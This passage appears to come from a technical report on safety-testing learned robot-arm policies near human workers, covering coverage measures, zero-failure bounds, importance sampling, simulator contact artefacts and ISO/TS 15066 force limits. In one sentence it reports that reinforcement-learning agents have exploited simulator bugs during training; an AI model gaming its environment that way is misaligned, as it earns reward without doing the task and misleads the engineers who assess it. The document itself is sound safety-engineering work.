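Suppose 500 simulated runs end without a violation. The engineers might report that the campaign covered all 60 situations on a list, or 1.5 percent of the worker's possible behaviours, or that at most 0.6 percent of reaches end in a violation. All three statements can describe the same 500 runs, so someone who reads only the word "coverage" can't tell which measure the engineers used.

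### Situations on a list

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposed measuring which external situations a robot has faced in testing. Software testers usually measure which parts of the program have run, but this can miss situations the program has no code for. If a robot's software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, a tester who works from the software will test those three and may never try snow.

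Their example is a simulated self-driving car. At a junction, each of four directions either has a road or doesn't, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes with at least one road. The self-driving car should meet another car, a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian at each shape, which makes 15 × 4 = 60 situations. A campaign that includes 45 of them has a situation coverage of 75 percent. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applies the same idea to a drone in a mine.

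Engineers also have to decide when a test counts as covering a situation. A loose rule counts "lorry at a T-junction" as covered if the map contains both, while a stricter rule counts it only if the car had to react to a lorry at that junction. For the robot arm at the table, the loose rule would count any scene with a worker in a grey sleeve, even if the arm had stopped before the sleeve came into view.

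Alexander and colleagues point out that a campaign can tick all 60 boxes without running a suitable test in any of them. A fault might appear only when the lorry comes from the north, the car comes from the east and both turn at once, but the list includes neither direction nor timing. Ticking a box after one run assumes that the robot behaves the same way throughout the box, which is called a uniformity hypothesis. This is doubtful for learned policies. The policy that Sagar and colleagues tested failed under bright red light but not under dim, so a single run could have ticked a "red light" box with a pass or a failure, depending on the brightness. Several varied runs per box would be safer.

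Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, tried situation coverage on a simulated cell in which an arm moved between a bench and a welder near a standing operator. They measured coverage against a list, drawn from a safety analysis, of three hazards, such as a collision, and two unsafe actions, such as moving while somebody is in the cell. They ran six campaigns of 1,000 runs, one random and five guided, and every campaign produced all five events. This 100 percent coverage means the cell was unsafe. Coverage would be zero in a well-protected cell, but also in a dangerous cell tested by a weak campaign, so engineers who want evidence of thorough testing should list circumstances that a safe robot can also encounter.

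Lesage and Alexander also split the events into single conditions, such as "the operator is at the bench". Full coverage required each condition to be both true and false at some point, and each pair of conditions to appear in all four combinations of true and false. The campaigns reached 75 percent coverage for single conditions and about 55 percent for pairs. They attribute the shortfall partly to impossible combinations, such as the operator standing at the bench and the welder at once.

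Most of the shortfall in pair coverage follows from the 75 percent coverage of single conditions. A condition is always either true or false, so 75 percent means that half of the conditions took both values and half never changed. Two conditions that change can produce four combinations, one that changes and one that doesn't can produce two, and two that never change produce one. Pair coverage could therefore average at most about 56 percent. The first step is to find out why half of the conditions never changed.

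The guided campaigns covered no more than the random one. This is weak evidence against guidance, because every run in five of the six campaigns included at least one listed event.

### Spread through a parameter space

A list counts very different reaches as one situation. A finer measure divides each parameter into steps and counts how many combinations the campaign has tried. The parts-supply study by Huck and colleagues has 266 feasible sequences and three motion parameters. With five levels per parameter, there are 266 × 5³ = 33,250 behaviours, and 500 runs cover at most 1.5 percent of them. With ten levels, there are 266,000, and the same runs cover at most 0.19 percent. If the engineers count only sequences, a campaign that simulates each one once has covered 100 percent. The percentage depends on the grid as much as on the tests, so it means little unless the engineers also report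 the step sizes.

Dispersion measures the biggest gap in coverage as a distance rather than a percentage. It is the largest distance between any point in the parameter space and the nearest test. In the earlier example with a hand's entry time (0 to 4 seconds) and speed (0.4 to 2.4 m/s), engineers could divide each range into ten steps and place a test in the middle of each of the 100 cells. Every possible reach would then be within 0.2 seconds and 0.1 m/s of a test. If they drew 100 reaches at random instead, about 37 cells would contain no test.

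Whether a gap of 0.2 seconds between tests is small enough depends on the policy. Tests at 2.0 and 2.2 seconds would miss a violation that occurs only when the hand enters between 2.05 and 2.15 seconds. Small gaps also become impractical as parameters are added, because testing every combination of ten values per parameter takes 1,000 runs for three parameters and ten billion for ten.

Testing all pairs of values is much cheaper. Ten factors with three levels each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. There are 45 pairs of factors with nine combinations of values each, or 405 value pairs, and each test covers 45 of them at once. A well-chosen set needs fewer than twenty tests to include every value pair. Three factors with two levels show how this works:

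| Test | Sleeve | Lamp | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bare arm | left | left |
| 2 | bare arm | right | right |
| 3 | grey | left | right |
| 4 | grey | right | left |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values, but the table has only four of the eight possible scenes. If the policy fails only when a left hand in a grey sleeve reaches in with the lamp on the left, it will pass all four tests. With the ten factors, fifteen tests can include at most 15 of the 27 value combinations (56 percent) for any three factors. Covering all pairs takes few tests and can find faults that need two factors, but if it finds no faults, that is only weak evidence that there are none that need three.

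### The zero-failure bound

Neither of these measures shows how often the robot would violate its limit. For that, engineers need a test distribution and runs drawn independently from it. If the violation rate is p, one run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

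p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 runs produce no violations, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1 percent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such campaign in twenty would end without a violation. At 99 percent confidence, the bound after n clean runs is about 4.6/n. One violation in n runs raises the 95 percent bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 percent for 3,000 runs. If the engineers retrain the policy after that violation, they are testing a new system, and the earlier clean runs no longer count towards the bound.

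Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) write in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies report success rates from roughly 20 to 40 real trials. Thirty trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is 9.5 percent or less. Their method adds simulated runs and corrects them with paired real trials, but it too requires scenes drawn independently from a stated distribution.

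Test runs can easily fail to be independent. If engineers draw 30 scenes and run each one 100 times, they may learn little more about new scenes from the 3,000 runs than from running each scene once. In the 6,000 episodes with Thumm and Althoff's safety layer, the moving arm never hit the person, so the formula would give 0.05 percent. That figure isn't a bound for any one policy or for workers in general, because the policy was still changing during training and every episode replayed the same recording.

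### Runs chosen by a search

The formula doesn't hold for a falsification search because each run depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose violations make up 1 percent of the test distribution and all of them involve late reaches from the left. A search that gets stuck on early reaches from the right can make 3,000 runs there without finding a violation. The formula would then give a bound of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the true rate. A good search that finds nothing may be better evidence than random testing, but 3/n doesn't measure how much better. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of random runs in advance and apply the formula only to those.

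Importance sampling makes it possible to favour dangerous scenes and still estimate the rate. The engineers draw scenes from a second distribution q that contains more dangerous scenes than the test distribution p, and correct for this with a weight w = p/q:

estimated rate = (1/N) × the sum of w over all runs with a violation

Suppose an awkward reach occurs in one cycle out of 1,000 and leads to forbidden contact 20 percent of the time. The engineers include an awkward reach in half of their 1,000 runs, so they give each of these runs a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the oversampling. Of the 500 awkward reaches, 100 end in contact, and none of the ordinary ones do. The estimated contact rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.02 percent. Random testing would need about 500,000 runs to produce as many contacts. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality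 World Model* (2026) gives a similar figure for Go2, a four-legged robot with a failure rate of about 0.036 percent. Random testing would need some 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

The estimate of 0.02 percent is precise only for the hazard the engineers already suspected. They ran 500 ordinary reaches without a violation, which limits the violation rate for ordinary reaches to at most 0.6 percent, thirty times the estimate. A single contact in those reaches would have added 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. Reporting the estimate without this bound makes the robot look much safer than the evidence supports.

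The method also requires q to give some probability to every scene where a violation can occur, because weighting can't correct for scenes that q never draws. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement* meets this condition by mixing in a small share of draws that can reach every scene. Methods that learn q from earlier runs can still sample a dangerous area too rarely, even if they don't exclude it. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) tested this on a problem with only two parameters and three failure regions. An existing adaptive method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The researchers could detect the bias by comparing the estimate with 100 million random samples, a check that someone testing a robot wouldn't have.

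Long runs cause a further problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. Over 100 steps, a weight of 0.9 per step gives the run a weight of 0.00003, while 1.1 per step gives nearly 14,000. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) makes the sampling distribution depend on the current state of the simulation. On four systems that act over many steps, this gave more accurate estimates than plain random sampling and earlier importance sampling.

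*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds an error limit that holds with a stated confidence for a finite number of runs. For a worker at a table, though, the weights require the probability p of each reach under normal working conditions, and a guarantee about sampling cannot correct a wrong value of p.

### Guarantees from a surrogate model

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, ask what engineers may conclude when a search finds no violation. Their algorithm, Part-X, estimates which parts of the scenario space contain violations:

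1. It runs tests in the whole space and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values.
2. If the predicted values for a region, including their uncertainty, are all positive, it classifies the region as satisfying the property. If they are all negative, it classifies the region as violating it.
3. It cuts every undecided region in two, runs more tests in each part and fits a separate model there.
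4. It keeps testing the classified regions and reopens any whose classification no longer holds.
5. It stops when the budget runs out or every region is classified or too small to cut.

The main result is the falsification volume, the share of the scenario space that violates the property. It is the probability that a uniformly random scenario violates the property, and it matches the probability under the test distribution only if all scenarios are equally likely. Pedrielli and colleagues interpret the volume as the probability that a violating input exists, which is misleading because a violating input certainly exists if violations fill 0.07 percent of the space.

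Researchers tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 fighter with a system meant to keep it from hitting the ground. The search varied three starting angles. They ran it 50 times at each of several starting altitudes, with up to 5,000 simulations each time. For comparison, they also ran 250,000 uniformly random simulations. The last three columns of the table give violations per million scenarios.

| Starting altitude | Part-X attempts that found a violation | Part-X estimate | Part-X upper bound | Random estimate |
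|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 | 687 | 702 | 679 |
| 2,338.2 ft | 23 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 2,350 ft | 0 | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0 |

At 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found violations that the random runs missed. At 2,338.5 feet it found none, but its upper bound stayed above zero, which is the kind of result an assessor needs. The estimates near this altitude seem to be too high, but that errs on the side of caution.

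At 2,350 feet the upper bound is 0.05 per million, although 250,000 random runs without a failure would support a bound of only 12 per million. The additional confidence comes from the surrogate model and depends on that model's assumptions. The proof assumes that the scenario space is closed and bounded, that the robustness value is bounded, and that the space divides into regions in which the value changes smoothly. It also assumes that the initial tests produce a model that passes cross-validation, and that the engineers know settings such as how quickly the correlation between scenarios falls with distance. In practice they have to estimate these settings from test data.

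A learned policy can break several of these conditions. Part-X allows sudden changes between regions, but its first tests can miss a narrow region with different behaviour. It also assumes a deterministic system, so its guarantee does not cover a policy that chooses its actions partly at random. Adding parameters can also greatly increase the number of runs. Cutting each of ten parameters once gives 1,024 regions, so the first division would take about 30,000 runs at the 30 initial tests per region used for the F-16. Pedrielli and colleagues name random systems and more parameters as future work. Engineers can try the method on a simulation with a handful of parameters, since *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that a Python falsification toolbox now includes it.

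### Rates per hour

Machine safety targets usually set a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour of operation, such as one per million hours. By the zero-failure bound, supporting that rate with testing alone takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years of continuous operation. A thousand simulators running at ten times real speed could complete those hours in under two weeks. It is harder to make the simulated hours resemble real work closely enough to count as evidence for that rate.

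Results per run look less reassuring when converted to results per hour, because the worker at the table reaches in every half-minute, or 120 times an hour.

| Clean simulated reaches | Upper bound per reach | The same bound over time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.2 violations per hour |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | one in about 8 hours |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | one in about 8,300 hours |
| 360 million | 0.0000008% | one in a million hours |

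A campaign of 3,000 reaches without a violation does not rule out a rate of one violation per shift. Most studies of learned policies could not run that many reaches for each scene.

Alexander and colleagues write that testing alone can't support a claim that software fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, although it can contribute to a stronger claim alongside other evidence. They also warn against leaving out situations because they seem too rare. Estimates of rare events are often wrong, so if the target is one in a million, engineers might need an estimate of one in 100 million before they can safely ignore a situation.

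Applying the hourly target directly to a learned policy would be a mistake. Huck explains that safety engineering has traditionally set failure probabilities for individual parts, such as sensors and actuators, while hazards can also arise when every part works as specified. For a protective stop, the target limits how often a fault, such as a stuck relay, leaves the worker unprotected. A policy that drives the gripper towards a grey sleeve has no broken part, and how often it does this depends on how often workers wear grey sleeves. If the policy commands a dangerous motion once an hour and the stop fails to catch one in 100,000 of these motions, harm would occur about once in 100,000 hours. This calculation assumes that the stop is no more likely to fail in scenes where the policy makes errors than in other scenes.

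### Planted faults and undiscovered failures

Engineers can test a search method by planting faults and counting how many it finds. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) used this approach to compare situation coverage with random test generation, and situation coverage did only very slightly better. A high coverage percentage is therefore poor evidence that a campaign finds faults better than random testing would.

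Planted faults also help engineers decide how often to repeat a search. One of the guided searches by Huck and colleagues found the protruding elbow joint in 8 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success, three attempts will all miss the hazard only 0.8 percent of the time. But ten attempts per planted fault are too few for a strong claim about the search, because the true chance could be as low as 44 percent, and three attempts would then all miss the hazard 18 percent of the time.

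Engineers could check what the search is able to find by planting faults of known size in a learned policy. To do this, they could add a small program that takes over from the policy in chosen scenes and sends the gripper towards the worker's hand. If the search reliably finds faults that fill 1 percent of the scenario space but rarely finds those that fill 0.01 percent, a clean result probably rules out faults of about the larger size but not the smaller. Some of the planted faults should start abruptly, with no gradual fall in robustness nearby, because a search that follows falling robustness values can easily miss them.

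Testers can also use the results to estimate how many real failure types remain undiscovered. If a search finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real failure types, it may have found 80 percent of the real ones too, which would leave three. Testers can also compare two searches. Suppose the first finds 12 types and the second finds 10, with 8 in common. The second search found two-thirds of the first one's types, so if it found two-thirds of all types, there are 15. The two searches found 14 between them, which would leave one.

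Both estimates are probably too low. Planted faults tend to be ones that engineers can easily imagine, and two searches with the same simulated worker tend to miss the same hazards. A third method uses only random runs and counts the failure types that have appeared exactly once. If 40 violations include five such types, the chance that the next violation will be of a new type is about 5/40, or 12.5 percent. This method doesn't require all types to be equally easy to find, but it fails for runs chosen by a search.

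All these estimates also depend on what counts as one type of violation, since a single flaw can produce many hazardous sequences. Grouping violations by cause is more useful to the engineers who have to fix them, but the cause is often unclear in a neural network.

### Situations nobody parameterised

These methods can find only hazards that the scenario parameters can represent. Huck and colleagues, for example, did not vary the worker's walking path, and they acknowledge that their worker model leaves out hazards from unexpected paths. Running all 33,250 behaviours would not have revealed such a hazard. Planted faults don't help either, because engineers can only test the search with faults that the simulator can represent.

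The zero-failure bound also doesn't cover situations that have zero probability in the test distribution. At the table, for example, a second worker might lean in to help, or a glove might catch on the gripper. If the simulator includes only one worker with bare hands, a million runs without a failure provide no information about either case.

A safety analysis can add missing situations to the list, but it has gaps too. In Lesage and Alexander's 6,000 runs, hazards sometimes occurred without any of the unsafe actions that were supposed to precede them. In some runs, the operator collided with an arm that wasn't moving. The analysis listed no unsafe action for this because it did not treat the operator's movement as something that needed control. The gap showed up in simulation only because the collision check covered more than the listed causes. Engineers should therefore keep their violation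 formulas general, even when they think they know how each violation would happen.

Engineers could also find missing situations by recording a random sample of real reaches at a comparable table and trying to reproduce each one with their scenario parameters. Any reach they can't reproduce points to a parameter they need to add. If they reproduce all of 500 independent reaches, the zero-failure bound limits the share of reaches that the parameters can't express to 0.6 percent. At 120 reaches an hour, such a reach could still occur roughly every hour and a half.

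## Contact forces in simulators and on measuring devices

A campaign can include every reach a worker might make and still give the wrong verdict if the simulator miscalculates contact force, because in power and force limiting the verdict depends on that force. Simulators can report a force in newtons for every contact, but the value depends heavily on how the physics engine, the program that computes the motion, models contact.

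### How physics engines compute contact

A physics engine updates the positions of all bodies in steps of a few milliseconds. After a step, two bodies may overlap slightly, and the engine has to push them apart.

MuJoCo, the engine behind LIBERO, uses soft constraints, which work like a damped spring. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* follows the same convention and gives the acceleration that the engine aims for as

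a = −bφ′ − kφ

where φ is the size of the overlap and φ′ is how fast it is changing. The engine calculates b and k from a time constant, which is roughly how long the overlap takes to disappear. It also scales the contact's stiffness to the masses involved, so a hand and a steel block with the same mass and settings respond alike. According to the documentation of MuJoCo, softness makes contact more realistic because the parts of a robot that touch things are usually soft. But the model has to be adapted to each system, so someone has to fit the settings to real hands and grippers.

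PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, uses hard constraints. It separates overlapping bodies within a single step, up to a maximum speed that users can set.

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a hand lying on the table at 0.5 m/s. Stopping the arm takes an impulse of 5 newton-seconds, and the average force is this impulse divided by the stopping time. Ignoring rebound and the flexibility of the arm gives these values:

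| How the engine stops the arm | Average force |
|---|---|
| Soft contact, over 20 ms | 250 N |
| Soft contact, over 8 ms | 625 N |
| Hard contact, in one step of 4 ms | 1,250 N |
| Hard contact, in one step of 2 ms | 2,500 N |

ISO/TS 15066 limits the force of a transient contact with the hand to 280 newtons. The first average is below that limit and the other three are above it, although the arm, hand and speed are the same. The impulse is the same in every row, so it is a more reliable quantity to take from a simulator than the peak force.

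The time step matters even more when an engine removes an existing overlap within one step. The separation speed is the overlap divided by the time step, and the force is the mass times that speed divided by the time step, so halving the time step doubles the speed and quadruples the force.

### Cans thrown out of baskets

In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues show how badly a contact calculation can go wrong. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and flags what they call contact artefacts, in which an object at a contact starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch could make it move.

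In one run, the learned policy LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s although the robot was not touching it, and the can flew out. In artefacts of this kind, the physics engine PhysX typically reported that the can overlapped the thin basket wall by about 2 centimetres, but in the 35 such runs that the researchers traced, the two were typically 15 millimetres apart. PhysX then removed the false overlap in one step, which takes a speed of 5.4 m/s for an overlap of 21.5 millimetres.

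Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a fixed threshold in the code that finds the closest points of two bodies. The code uses this threshold to reject very thin triangles, but in PhysX 5.3.1 it also rejects a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres. With the much smaller threshold of version 5.4.0, the code returned none of the 20 false contacts they had traced and kept all four real ones.

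On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained an artefact, but the artefact did not necessarily cause the failure. When the researchers replayed runs that had an artefact with a cap on the separation speed, only 21 of the 40 failed runs passed, and 10 of 19 successful runs failed. In new runs with the smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times out of 100, compared with 89 before, and no run had an artefact.

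None of these tasks involved a person or a force limit. The can weighs 10 grams, so even a jump of 4.4 m/s within one step corresponds to only about 11 newtons. With a 10-kilogram arm and a free hand of 0.6 kilograms, the same false overlap would produce about 760 newtons, almost three times the limit, without any real contact. A search that maximises contact force would tend to find such errors. Zhou and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning agents have exploited simulator bugs during training.

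They also compared engines by placing the can inside the basket wall in 300 poses and letting go. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and moved at least 4 centimetres.

| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
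| MuJoCo, time constant 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, time constant 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

Raising the number of solver iterations, which engineers often do to get a more accurate result, nearly doubled the exit speed here. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the step size, so the effect of step size described above is based only on arithmetic.

General advice on settings may not help with a particular fault. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* recommends a larger contact offset, the distance at which the engine starts to prepare for a collision. For the can, however, reducing the offset from 10 millimetres to 1 worked better, leaving artefacts in only 4 of 37 affected runs.

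MuJoCo produced fewer and slower artefacts, but it cannot correct a badly built scene. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting states, objects begin up to 37.7 millimetres inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 m/s before the policy acts. A falsification search that chooses the positions of objects and hands can easily create such overlaps, so it should reject any starting state that contains one.

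### Replaying a counterexample with one setting changed

SimuGuard replays a run by rebuilding the scene and applying the recorded motor commands. The replay doesn't use the policy or the cameras, so differences between rendered images cannot affect the result. It has to start from the first step because PhysX keeps internal contact data that a saved state doesn't include. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* also recommends this.

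Zhou and colleagues then changed one setting 0.1 seconds before the first artefact. Everything up to that moment matched the recording exactly, so any later difference came from the changed setting. Of 21 failed runs with the can, 18 passed with the separation speed capped, 14 with a can ten times heavier and 12 with more solver iterations. As a control, they applied the cap to 133 runs without an artefact, and no outcome changed. Keeping the cap on for whole runs, however, reduced LingBot-VA's success rate on one task from 90 to 50 percent.

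The same procedure could help to identify spurious counterexamples to a force limit, although Zhou and colleagues used it only for task success:

1. Record the motor commands and the simulated worker's movements.
2. Replay the run unchanged and confirm that it matches the recording.
3. Replay it several more times, changing one setting just before the contact, such as the time constant, the contact offset or the cap on separation speed.
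4. If the violation persists under every plausible setting, treat it as a fault to repair. If it depends on the setting, inspect the contact and measure the force on a real arm.

A violation that disappears when the run is replayed with different contact settings may still be real, because a very soft contact can hide a dangerous impact. A violation that persists may still have the wrong force, because every replay repeats any error in the simulated masses and shapes. Engineers should also replay some runs that stayed just under the limit, because a different setting may reveal a missed hazard.

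Recorded motor commands also include the arm's reaction to the original force. This matters little for the first force peak, which usually comes before the arm can react. But to find out how long a hand stays trapped, engineers have to let the protective stop respond to the new force during the replay.

### The model behind the speed limits

ISO/TS 15066 avoids the details of a contact solver by treating the arm and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. At the moment of greatest compression, all the energy of their relative motion is in the spring:

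½μv² = ½kx²

Here v is the relative speed, k is the stiffness of the body part and x is the compression. The reduced mass μ combines the mass of the arm, m_r, with that of the body part, m_h:

1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

The peak force is kx, which gives F = v√(μk). The highest permissible speed is therefore

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

For the hand, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) use the ISO/TS 15066 values of 0.6 kilograms for mass, 75 newtons per millimetre for stiffness and 280 newtons for the transient force limit. If the arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, the reduced mass μ is 0.57 kilograms and the speed limit is 1.36 m/s. A hand clamped against the table can't move away, so its mass is effectively infinite and μ rises to 10 kilograms.

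| | Free hand | Clamped hand |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced mass | 0.57 kg | 10 kg |
| Duration of the contact | 9 ms | 36 ms |
| Speed limit for 280 N | 1.36 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Speed limit for 140 N | 0.68 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

Contact with a free hand lasts just over two 4-millisecond time steps, which is less than half of MuJoCo's default time constant. Neither engine can reproduce such a short contact accurately at these settings.

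The last row is included because published copies of the specification's table differ. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the same mass and stiffness for the hand but a maximum force of 140 newtons. This is the limit for lasting contact, and the transient limit is twice as high. Someone who copies the number without checking which limit it is can halve or double the permitted speed.

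### A hand that is clamped only briefly

Suppose the gripper strikes a hand lying on the table, detects the contact and retracts within a tenth of a second. Kirschner and colleagues found that the specification does not classify this contact consistently. An early definition counts any contact in which the body part can't recoil as lasting, which would make the limit 140 newtons. A later definition also requires the force to continue for an extended time, so it would not count this contact as lasting. But the contact isn't clearly transient either, because the hand could not recoil.

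A TÜV Austria Group white paper treats a contact as transient if it lasts at most half a second and the person can then withdraw. Someone who adopts this reading might also use the formula for a free hand and allow 1.36 m/s. At that speed, the same formula gives a force of almost 1,200 newtons on a clamped hand. If the hand is treated as clamped, the permitted speed is 0.32 m/s under the limit for transient contact and 0.16 m/s under the limit for lasting contact. The permitted speed for the same contact differs by a factor of more than eight, depending on the reading.

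The revised standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, may not settle the matter. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it describes a contact as transient if the body part can recoil or retract after the impact. A hand that is free again once the gripper lifts could arguably meet that description.

A falsification test must use one of two readings of the force limits. The force formulas described earlier set the limit by contact duration, so a briefly clamped hand gets the higher limit. Under the stricter reading, the lower limit would apply whenever the hand has a surface behind it.

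### Measured and predicted forces

A force and pressure measuring device takes the place of the body part. Its spring and damping material are chosen to imitate that part, and it records the force throughout the contact. Its software compares the force in the first short phase with the transient limit and the force after that with the lasting limit, whether or not a real hand could have recoiled. A device fixed to a table can't recoil, so it reproduces a clamped hand.

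Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms into such a device at speeds calculated for a clamped hand and the 280-newton limit. They tested each arm at a central and an outer position in its workspace.

| Arm | Speed | Force, central position | Force, outer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
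| Techman TM5 | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

Five of the eight forces exceeded the limit. The published speeds are 8 to 10 percent lower than those the formula gives, so the predicted force is about 255 newtons in every case. The highest measured force was about 1.65 times the prediction. Kirschner and colleagues did not test the speeds calculated for a free hand, because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most the device could take.

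The results for a person's back are harder to interpret. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the model mostly overestimates these forces, because most measurements were well below the limit of 420 newtons. But the arms moved more slowly than that limit allows. For the Franka arm, the formula gives a maximum speed of 1.02 m/s, while the paper lists 0.63 m/s for one pair of tests. At that lower speed, the formula predicts 260 newtons, fairly close to the measured 300 and 237 newtons.

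Part of the disagreement concerns the effective mass of the arm, which is how heavy it seems to whatever it hits. ISO/TS 15066 takes half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. A more detailed method accounts for the arm's pose and the direction of the impact:

1/m_r = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of impact, M describes how the arm's mass resists joint acceleration, and J relates joint speeds to gripper speed.

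For the Franka arm, the simple rule gives a mass of 5.5 kilograms and the detailed method gives 2.9. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi call the simple rule conservative because a higher mass leads to a lower speed limit. In the measurements, even the simple rule allowed speeds that were too high. At the 0.55 m/s allowed by the detailed method, the forces rose to 413 and 347 newtons. Kirschner and colleagues explain that a realistic model would also need to include how sensitively the arm detects contact and its braking distance.

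The dispute hardly matters for a free hand, because the hand is so light that its mass mostly determines the reduced mass. Halving the arm's mass from 10 to 5 kilograms raises the speed limit by only 3 percent for a free hand, but by 41 percent for a clamped one.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm behave as if it were lighter, so that it may move faster. When the arm hits a hand that is free to move, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after the first touch, so the controller has very little time to act. Measurements would have to confirm the benefit before anyone relied on the higher speed.

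### Which force claims a simulation supports

Simulation can rank some contacts by severity. For one arm in one pose, a faster impact produces more force, and clamping a hand is worse than hitting a free one. Comparisons between poses or between arms are less reliable. The two-mass model predicted nearly the same force for all eight contacts in the table, but the measured values ranged from 228 to 427 newtons. A full simulation of the arm might rank them better, but it would also have to be checked against measurements.

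Simulation is also useful for choosing what to measure, as Hartmann and colleagues suggest. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that measuring one contact position for one body part takes about 0.87 hours, so three positions and two body parts take more than five hours. A learned policy could touch the worker in far more poses than anyone can measure. A search in simulation can find the fastest contacts and those that trap a hand, and engineers can then test these on the measuring device. Given the errors measured on the four arms, any contact with a predicted force above about half the limit is a sensible candidate for measurement. Engineers should also measure a few contacts with low predicted forces, since those predictions may be wrong.

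Measured forces can also replace the contact solver in part of the search. Kirschner and colleagues propose maps that show the force an arm produces at different speeds and positions. The simulator would then supply only the speed, position and body region at first contact, and the map would supply the force. Such a map is valid only for the arm, load and collision settings used in the measurements.

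Engineers still have to measure the force on a hand to support a claim that it stays below 280 newtons, and according to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-2:2025 requires this measurement. The same applies to pressure, because a physics engine that treats bodies as rigid doesn't calculate how skin spreads around the edge of a part. To repeat fewer measurements after retraining the policy, engineers can measure at the highest speed the safety functions allow. Retraining can't raise that speed, but it can bring the arm into new poses, so engineers have to rerun the search for contacts and measure any worse poses.

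## Tests run both in simulation and on real robots

A measuring device can check a predicted force, but not whether the policy would have moved the real arm to the predicted point of contact. Researchers check this with paired tests, running the same policy in matching simulated and real scenes and comparing the outcomes. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of manipulation tasks for a robot arm, reproduces each simulated layout on the real table by projecting the outlines of the simulated objects into the overhead camera's view.

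A simulator can correctly predict which of two policies is better, how often a policy fails, or which scenes make it fail, but accuracy on one of these doesn't guarantee accuracy on the others. Suppose one policy breaks a safety limit in 2 percent of simulated runs and 20 percent of real ones, and another does so in 4 and 40 percent. The ranking is right, but the simulated rates are a tenth of the real ones. Or suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 scenes in simulation and in 10 different ones in reality. The failure rates match, but every simulated counterexample is spurious and none of the real failures appear in simulation. Wan and colleagues use the term "outcome preservation" for when an individual simulated run ends in the same success or failure as the real one would.

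An engineer choosing between two versions of a policy needs to know only how they rank. The engineer needs the failure rate to decide whether a worker may stand at the table, and needs counterexamples that also occur on the real robot to fix faults.

### Rankings by task success

Simulators have done fairly well at ranking policies by task success. *SO-101 Bench* tested four learned policies and a language-model agent that directs one of them, running each 45 times in simulation and 45 times on the real arm. The five ranked in the same order in both, which would happen by chance one time in 120.

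Simulated and real results do not always agree this closely. Zhou and colleagues compared them for eight models on seven tasks from another benchmark, RoboDojo. The simulator ranked four of the 28 possible pairs of models in the wrong order. Correcting the scores for solver artefacts did not change the order of any pair, so the artefacts were not the reason.

### ManiGuard's policies on a real arm

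Peng and colleagues ran three fine-tuned policies on a real Franka arm and in matching simulated scenes from their ManiGuard benchmark, and compared safety as well as task success. One task was to take an object from a cluttered table, and the other was to open a drawer and leave its path clear. Dropping objects or knocking them over counted as a violation.

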